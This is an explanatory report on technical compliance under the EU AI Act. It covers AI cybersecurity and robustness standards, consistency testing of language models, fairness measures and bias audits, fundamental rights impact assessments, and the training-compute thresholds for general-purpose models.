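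The main European text on AI cybersecurity is the draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It was open for public comment in Germany until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. Under the draft, a provider first establishes the circumstances in which the system works, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats and the resulting risks. For each of the five problems that Article 15 names, from tampered training data to model flaws, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. Unlike the wording of Article 15(5), the draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions.

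The draft has a chapter on testing, which covers what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge, which events trigger a new test, and acceptance criteria. Its scope section says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its guiding principles state that nobody can eliminate every risk, and they let a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Applying the draft will therefore still require some judgement. It defines an adversarial example, for instance, as an input with a "small" change that causes very different and unwanted behaviour, and what counts as small depends on the system.

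There is no comparable draft for robustness yet. CEN/CENELEC began work on a separate standard for it only in August 2026.

### Consistency in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly at random. It can also answer poorly when the question is reworded. For a high-risk system built on such a model, both are robustness issues, even though nothing has gone wrong in the system's environment.

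The gap between single answers and consistent ones is largest when a test requires consistency across both repeated runs and variants of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or layout but keep the logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

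If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, its ordinary accuracy on that question, called pass@1, is c / n. The stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that k runs drawn from the n are all correct:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct runs out of six, pass@1 is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 33%. The score for a family, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 of its four questions and so requires sixteen correct answers. One wrong run in a family is enough to bring its score down from 100% to 33%.

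The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the stricter family pass^4 measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Each of the top five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

One can't calculate the strict score from the ordinary one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and if its mistakes had been independent, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row in about 70% of families. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes. A provider can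 distinguish the two kinds of failure by repeating each question several times. Taking the majority answer helps only with the occasional mistakes.

Results also differ between variants of the same question. In most families where one of the twelve best models failed, it failed on only one of the four variants and solved the other three in every run. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A provider who tests only one wording could easily miss such a failure.

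Extra reasoning only partly solves the problem. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 points on vision. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The people in the comparison answered each original question once, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent. The study also counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for a harmless puzzle. In a high-risk system, however, stopping and calling for a human may be the behaviour Recital 75 describes, and a provider should count such stops separately from wrong answers.

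The method can be applied to other systems. The provider of a CV-screening tool could run each application four times, in several layouts, and count how often all the decisions are correct. The provider's choice of layouts and number of runs would affect the score. If errors are independent, a tool that is right 95% of the time gets four runs in a row right 81% of the time, and sixteen in a row only 44% of the time.

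### Systems that keep learning

Systems that continue to learn after sale can create feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to eliminate or reduce these loops.

Suppose a benefits authority has two districts, and 5% of the claims in each are ineligible. Its system sends 600 claims from the north and 400 from the south to investigators, who find 30 ineligible claims in the north and 20 in the south. If the system learns from these totals, it will estimate that the north has 50% more ineligible claims. If it then divides investigations in proportion to the totals, it will send 600 and 400 again next year, and the new totals will seem to confirm the estimate. If it gives the north more than a proportional share, the gap will grow every year.

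An accuracy test on the investigated claims won't reveal the problem, because the system selected them. The authority needs some data that the system did not influence. It could investigate a random sample from each district every year, which would show the same 5% in both. It could also keep a fixed set of old cases and test every new version on them, to see whether learning has made the system worse at something it used to do well. The fixed set gradually goes out of date, so it can't replace the random sample.

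The duty applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A provider can produce the same loop by retraining its product once a year on its customers' results and selling it as a new version. The wording does not make clear whether the duty covers that case.

### A storm that nobody tested

Suppose the provider improves the motorway system until it stays above 86% in rain, glare, snow and fog. An operator in southern Spain installs it. Saharan dust later turns the air orange, the system reports a clear lane, and a lorry hits a stopped car. Was the system robust?

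The system was robust by every figure in the provider's file, but those figures are relative to a list of disturbances that did not include dust. A certificate would not have helped, since dust changes an image far more than a radius of the size calculated above would cover. Article 15(4) contains no such list and requires resilience to problems that may occur in the environment in which the system operates. Saharan dust reaches southern Spain often enough for a careful provider to have thought of it. The same omission would be much easier to excuse for a system sold only in Finland.

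The provider might rightly answer that no list can be complete, which is why the fail-safe plans in Recital 75 matter so much here. A system that can't identify dust can still detect that an image is unlike anything in its training data and alert an operator.

The provider can test whether the system calls for help in unfamiliar weather by withholding one kind of weather during development. Suppose it trains the system without snow and then shows it 1,000 snowy clips. The system calls an operator for 850 of them and decides the other 150 itself, 30 of them wrongly. Those 30 are silent errors, or 3% of all the snowy clips. The provider must also report how often the system calls for help on ordinary days, because a system that always calls makes no silent errors but is useless. The test covers only the kinds of weather that somebody thought to withhold, and dust may be harder to detect than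 snow.

The crash alone doesn't prove a breach, since "as resilient as possible" can't mean resilient to everything. The provider's case would be fairly strong if it had chosen its test conditions by studying the places where it sells the system, told operators what those conditions were, and built in a fail-safe that worked on withheld weather. If it had only run the four standard disturbances, its case would be weak, however high the scores. After the accident, dust is a known hazard, so the next version has to be tested for it.

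## Bias and risk to fundamental rights

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose a CV-screening tool makes the right decision for 95% of 800 applicants under 50, but for only 70% of 200 applicants over 50. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its error rate is six times as high for the older applicants (30%) as for the younger ones (5%).

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Article 9 requires them to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social security. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on these rights before they start using it.

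### What Article 10 asks of data

The amended Article 10, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the data for training, tuning and testing a system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible".

Representativeness is fairly easy to measure. If people over 50 make up 20% of the applicants a tool will judge but only 5% of its training data, their share of the data is a quarter of what it should be. But even a proportionate dataset can contain too few members of a small group to estimate the tool's error rate for that group reliably. The Act lets a provider meet the requirements through a combination of datasets, so the provider can test the tool on a separate, larger sample of that group.

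Errors are harder to find, because a record can be correct and still misleading. If a company's recruiters used to turn down good older applicants, its files record those decisions accurately, but a tool that learns from the files will treat age as a sign of unsuitability. Article 10 therefore also requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure, for example that past hiring decisions measure suitability.

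Checking for bias often requires sensitive data. A provider can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added, allows this where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Before July 2026, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI. The sensitive data must not reach other parties, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Read literally, these conditions make it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the calculation.

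### Statistical bias, unequal errors and discrimination

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is systematically too high or too low. A tool that rates every applicant ten points too low is biased in this sense, even though it treats all groups alike. Unequal error rates are a different problem, in which a system is wrong more often about one group than another.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding that statistics alone cannot establish. Under EU law, direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, requiring fluent German may exclude many immigrants. An employer could probably justify that requirement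 for a translator but not for a warehouse worker who hardly needs the language, even though the selection rates could be identical in both cases.

### Three fairness measures that conflict

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, of which three are especially common:

- The selection-rate ratio divides the share of one group that a system selects by the share of another group. A ratio of 1 means equal selection.
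- Equal error rates mean that the system wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people in each group, and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable people.
- Equal calibration means that an output is equally good evidence in each group. If 80% of the invited applicants in one group are suitable, so are 80% in the other, and the rejected applicants also match.

CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, a technical report on bias in AI, calls equal selection "demographic parity" and equal error rates "equalized odds".

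Suppose a CV-screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The groups have different base rates, meaning that the share of suitable applicants differs between them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 380 |
| Applicants the tool invites | 500 | 300 |
| Invited and suitable | 400 | 240 |
| Rejected although suitable | 100 | 140 |
| Share of invited who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
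| Share of rejected who are suitable | 20% | 20% |
| Share of suitable who get an invitation | 80% | 63% |
| Share of unsuitable who get an invitation | 20% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The tool is equally calibrated for both groups, so an employer can trust its invitations equally for each. But a suitable applicant from group B is almost twice as likely to be turned away as one from group A, and the selection-rate ratio is only 0.6.

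The provider could equalise the error rates by adjusting the tool to invite 80% of the suitable and 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group B too. It would then invite 428 people from group B, of whom 304, or 71%, are suitable. Calibration would no longer be equal across the two groups, and the selection-rate ratio would still be only 0.86. If the provider instead invited 500 people from each group, at most 76% of group B's invitations could go to suitable people, because the group has only 380 suitable applicants.

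The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, r the share of its suitable members whom the tool invites, and f the share of its unsuitable members whom it invites. Then

selection rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If a tool invites a share r of suitable people and a share f of unsuitable people in both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (r − f) × (p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the shares of suitable people in each group. When p_A and p_B differ, the selection rates are equal only if r equals f, which means the tool invites suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate and is no better than a lottery.

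Equal error rates also conflict with equal calibration, because

share of invited who are suitable = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose two groups of applicants have different base rates of suitability, and a screening tool invites the same share of suitable people from each group and the same share of unsuitable people. Invited people from the group with the higher base rate are then more likely to be suitable, unless the tool never invites an unsuitable person. The share of suitable people among those rejected also differs between the groups, unless the tool never rejects a suitable person. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version of this result for risk scores, with exceptions only for perfect prediction and equal base rates. If two groups of equal size contain 500 and 380 suitable people, even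 a perfect tool would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.76, because it would invite exactly those people.

The base rates may be wrong. If the recruiters who judged the test applications underrated group B, its true base rate could be 50%, and the calibration and error rates would both be calculated from faulty judgments. The selection-rate ratio doesn't use the recruiters' judgments, so it avoids this problem, but it also can't distinguish prejudice from a real difference in qualifications.

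Article 10 names none of these measures. A provider can therefore choose one by which its tool looks fair, and a critic can choose another by which it looks unfair, and both can calculate correctly. Discrimination law offers some guidance, because Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. A claim of indirect discrimination begins with a comparison of outcomes, for which the selection-rate ratio is useful evidence. The employer then has to justify the difference, which requires showing that the tool picks suitable people. A provider that reports only one of the three measures leaves its customers poorly prepared for such a case.

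Correcting a disparity between groups can also create legal risk. If the provider sets a lower pass score for group B, rejected applicants from group A who scored the same as successful applicants from group B may complain of direct discrimination. EU law allows positive action for disadvantaged groups only within limits. It is usually safer to remove an irrelevant criterion that holds group B back, such as a penalty for career breaks.

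### A law that fixes the formula

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, avoids the choice by prescribing one measure. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion needs a bias audit by an independent auditor from within the past year. It must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of them, the auditor calculates

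impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

For the tool in the table, group B's impact ratio is 30% / 50% = 0.6.

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss differences at the top of the ranking, which matter more to an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants. Ratios are also unstable for small categories. If a tool selects 6 of 20 people from one category and half of the largest category, selecting one more person from the smaller category raises the ratio from 0.6 to 0.7. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

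Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and continue to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. As a rule of thumb, US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 does not adopt this figure as a limit.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool.

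*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, also found weak enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law, since applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them.

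New York's experience suggests that a fixed formula only makes results comparable. Regulators still need to know who uses the tools, and the law has to set a minimum acceptable ratio.

### Draft standards on bias and datasets

European standards could give Article 10 some of the detail it lacks. CEN and CENELEC issued a draft bias standard, prEN 18283, in English in November 2026. It defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, and it covers both bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm.

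The draft's scope refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Taken alone, this would let a company exclude biases by leaving them out of its specification. A provider could specify only equal calibration, for example, and not count a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 as bias. The scope adds "in the context of the AI Act", which should prevent this, since the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not they consider them unwanted.

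A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers datasets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and a method for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct training, validation and test data are. This should make it easier to check claims about data, such as the share of over-50s in the earlier example.

The drafts are less likely to settle which kind of fairness the law requires. *Standardised bias?*, a critique of the role of European standards bodies, points out that even technical experts strongly disagree about bias and fairness, which makes consensus hard to reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expects neither the Act nor its standards to answer the legal and political questions behind the requirements. A standard that made every provider calculate the same few measures in the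 same way would still be an improvement, because customers and inspectors could compare products.

### When is a remaining risk acceptable?

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its system, estimate them, reduce them, and update the analysis with experience from actual use. It must consider correct use, foreseeable misuse, and effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information.

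Some risk always remains, and Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or by what criterion, so in practice the provider judges first and an authority may disagree later.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and preferred amendments by the Parliament that introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The final text requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". That wording still doesn't mention cost, so it raises the same problem as "as resilient as possible" in Article 15.

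CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May version of the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the process it describes, management adopts a policy, and the provider sets separate criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, plans its tests, applies controls in a set order of priority and keeps everything in a risk management file.

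The draft builds on product safety, where analysts trace how a hazard leads to harm in a particular situation. For the CV-screening tool, the hazard might be a lack of older people in the training data, the hazardous situation might be a 58-year-old applying for a job, and the harm might be that the applicant loses a fair chance at it. An annex covers criteria for judging whether an interference with fundamental rights is acceptable, but it is informative, which in a standard means it contains no requirements.

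### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A provider can't foresee every use of its product, so *Article 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do one when they use systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. So must any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that provides no public services doesn't have to do one for a CV-screening tool.

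The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they may face, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page adds that the duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update any outdated information. The deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority.

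The Commission published a draft of that template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1), and it comes with a draft explanatory notice. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027. The announcement mentions no scale for severity or likelihood, and Article 27 doesn't prescribe one, although the Act's definition of risk implies that a deployer must consider both.

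*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note from the Commission's research department for researchers applying for EU funds, sets out a more detailed method. The note is not official EU guidance, but its method is meant to fit the AI Act. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that an assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right.

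The benefits system from the section on accuracy can illustrate the method. It wrongly flags 5% of eligible claims, or 4,950 out of 99,000. For the right to social security, an assessor might choose these ratings:

| | An officer checks each flag the same day | The authority stops payment at once |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium | Medium |
| People exposed | High | High |
| Gravity | Low | Very high |
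| Effort to put right | Low | High |

The software and its error rate are the same in both columns, but the authority's procedure changes the severity. The provider's tests can therefore supply evidence about probability, but most of the evidence about severity has to come from the deployer. The assessor also has to decide whether 5% counts as "medium", and the Act has no rule for that.

APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, has released a similar program, free to use, that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

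### Can harms to rights be scored?

Mantelero's method deliberately avoids numbers and averages, which can hide a serious risk to a single right. Suppose a system poses a very high risk to one right and a low risk to nine others. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average is 1.3, which looks close to harmless.

Other methods calculate a numerical score. A matrix published by MediaLaws (2025) for a system called LoanLens gives the interference with human dignity an intensity of 10 and an effort of remediation of 2. The average, 6, is the severity, which is multiplied by a probability level of 1 to give an impact score of 6%. The freedom to conduct a business gets the same score. A harm with an intensity of 6 and an effort of remediation of 6 would have the same severity, so the final score does not distinguish a grave harm that is easy to reverse from one that is moderate in both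 respects.

Multiplying severity by likelihood causes another problem, because the levels on such scales only put harms in order. With levels numbered 1 to 4, a harm of severity 4 and likelihood 1 scores 4, and one of severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. If an assessor numbers the same four levels 1, 2, 4 and 10, the first harm scores 10 and the second scores 8, so the ranking reverses even though both harms are still judged to be at the same levels.

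Many lawyers make the more basic objection that courts decide whether a right has been violated, and a low probability of violation doesn't excuse one that occurs. Under the Charter, any limitation of a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. A risk score doesn't show whether a limitation meets these conditions. If an authority's tool unlawfully excludes one disabled applicant a year, a rating of "low" doesn't make the exclusion lawful. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, accordingly asks for assessments that take a rights-based approach, and for meaningful public consultation on the template.

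Defenders of scoring can justify ratings as a way of setting priorities. An assessment before use deals with harms that haven't happened yet, so it has to consider how likely they are. Courts also consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. And an authority with twenty possible harms and a limited budget needs some way to decide which to tackle first. But these reasons don't justify treating a low rating as permission, and the legal test has to come first.

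Ratings are most informative when they compare risks to the same right in the same system. For example, it is useful to know whether same-day checks reduce the gravity of a wrong flag from very high to low. The claim that a "high" risk to privacy equals a "high" risk to freedom of expression is much harder to defend.

The result also depends on who does the rating. A deployer that has already paid for a system has a reason to find its risks low. A guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, summarised in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), recommends structured deliberation on severity and likelihood with the people who may be affected or their representatives. The benefits authority could ask its own staff and a group of claimants to rate the same harms separately. If the staff rate a two-week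 stop in payments as "medium" and the claimants rate it as "very high", the authority should find out why before it submits either answer.

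## Training compute

Training compute is much easier to quantify than harm to a fundamental right. It is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the upper tier, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

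### The lower line at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one based on training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, generate speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

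The figure is based on a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission took eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated that their training had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

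This threshold is only indicative, and it can misclassify models in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one task. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it competently performs many different tasks. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and chose it largely because providers can calculate it easily, whereas testing generality directly is hard.

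### Two ways of counting

A provider can estimate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware. For most large language models, the architecture method is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

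6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is general-purpose but stays below the upper threshold. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count only the active parameters for these models in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it with five others on classifying general-purpose models.

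The hardware method is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually achieved. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

10,000 × (5.18 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is twice the upper threshold, and it matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, for OpenAI's GPT-4.

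The hardware method counts all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique, but it can't separate training from other work on the same chips. The architecture method can separate the stages of training, but it requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which many companies keep secret.

### What goes into the count

For the 10^23 line, only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts. The 10^25 line uses a broader, cumulative total. The AI Act's *Recital 111* includes pre-training (the long first stage on a huge body of data), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which is later training for particular abilities. The guidelines add detail:

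| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later training of the parameters | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer builds in | Training a "parent" model from whose outputs the new model learns |
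| | Failed experiments, and training auxiliary models that score the new model's answers |

The rule on synthetic data can determine which tier a model is in. Suppose 3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example came from an earlier model of the same size, and the developer kept one sample in ten. The earlier model generated 30 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token, which took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. If the developer makes the synthetic data public, the total drops back to 6.3 × 10^24, even though the model is the same.

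Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a developer can train many models on that data and because counting it would treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting it, and the Commission followed the recital.

The two texts differ even more on combined models. If a developer builds one model out of ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines appear to require the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because combining models mostly pools their existing abilities. The choice of definition can change the result tenfold, far more than any likely arithmetic error.

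### How large the error may be

The guidelines accept any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore be above or below the threshold. The guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate, so a provider that expects 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission but must keep monitoring the total.

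A 30% margin is hard to meet. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of 2. One reason is utilisation, which usually lies between 20% and 60%. In the hardware example, those two values would give estimates of 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25. Another reason is number format, because many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a provider that uses the peak speed for the wrong format will be off by a factor of 2.

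The architecture formula works well when the inputs are known. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple version gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both estimates are well over the threshold, and errors of this size matter only to the few providers whose models are close to it.

### Modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original was classed as a model with systemic risk, the new model is too, and the company takes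 on all the systemic-risk duties. When the original provider continues training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the compute to its total.

If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For the largest models, this is much lower than the limit that applies when the compute is known. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that knows this figure could use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a modification before it became a provider, while one that doesn't would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/46 as much.

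The one-third rule is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20% of its R1 model's training compute on the later stage that improved its reasoning, or about a quarter of the compute spent on pre-training. An outside company could have done the same training on the base model without becoming a provider.

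### Does compute predict capability?

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying the models that deserve scrutiny. The argument rests on three premises: compute predicts capability, capability predicts risk, and compute is known before release and hard to disguise. Heim is also one of Erben's co-authors.

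There is good evidence that training compute is linked to capability on average. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Compute also helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks, although Erben and colleagues describe that correlation as weak. It is an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task.

As training methods and data improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match an older one trained with more. But developers have tended to use these gains to train larger models, and those with the most compute also have access to good methods. Compute is therefore still useful for identifying the leading models of a given year, even though a fixed threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability.

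Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a more serious problem. Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example takes it another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Including this brings the smaller model's total to 8.3 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold, even though some of its ability comes from the parent's training. Counting the parent's training in full would be no better, because every small model that had learned a little from a large one would then be placed in the upper tier.

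The count also excludes computation done when a model is used. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which often improves their performance without changing their training compute. Erben and colleagues consider this computation outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it takes place downstream. That is a fair reason not to add it to a developer's total, but as a result, two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

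In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. When training relies heavily on this method, generating the attempts can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. The Commission's definition should include the compute used to generate attempts, since they are private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the large pre-training run, which would leave this compute out.

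Even in a complete count, every operation has equal weight, although later training can improve a model unusually much per operation. In one experiment cited by Erben and colleagues, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Such gains are often narrow, however, and the techniques seem to work best on models that have already had a lot of pre-training.

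### Does capability predict risk?

A model that can write better code can also write better malware, so it is hard to deny some connection between capability and risk. But Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship is poorly understood and changes over time. A capability may become less dangerous once defenders have it too.

Algorithmic progress and distillation let developers reproduce a model's capabilities with less training compute. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can help an amateur make a pathogen, smaller models may be able to do so a few years later. A compute threshold may give early warning of the danger, but it will miss many of the models that pose it later. Reinforcement learning can also improve one dangerous skill, such as hacking, with little effect on general ability. The same model may also give more dangerous help to a user who can pay for more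 computation when running it.

Risk also depends on how many people use a model and for what. CERRE (2025) criticises thresholds based on compute alone as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that rules shouldn't depend on the technique used. The Act partly compensates for its narrow threshold by letting the Commission consider a model's reach when it designates models individually.

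### Is compute known early and hard to disguise?

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, but they can test its abilities only once it exists. Large training runs cost millions and take months, so developers plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the main run whether it will exceed the threshold. The guidelines require an estimate before that run starts, and the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin then.

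This advantage shrinks as developers do more of their training later. A provider that keeps updating a model may cross the compute threshold long after release. It also can't know in advance how much computation its customers will use.

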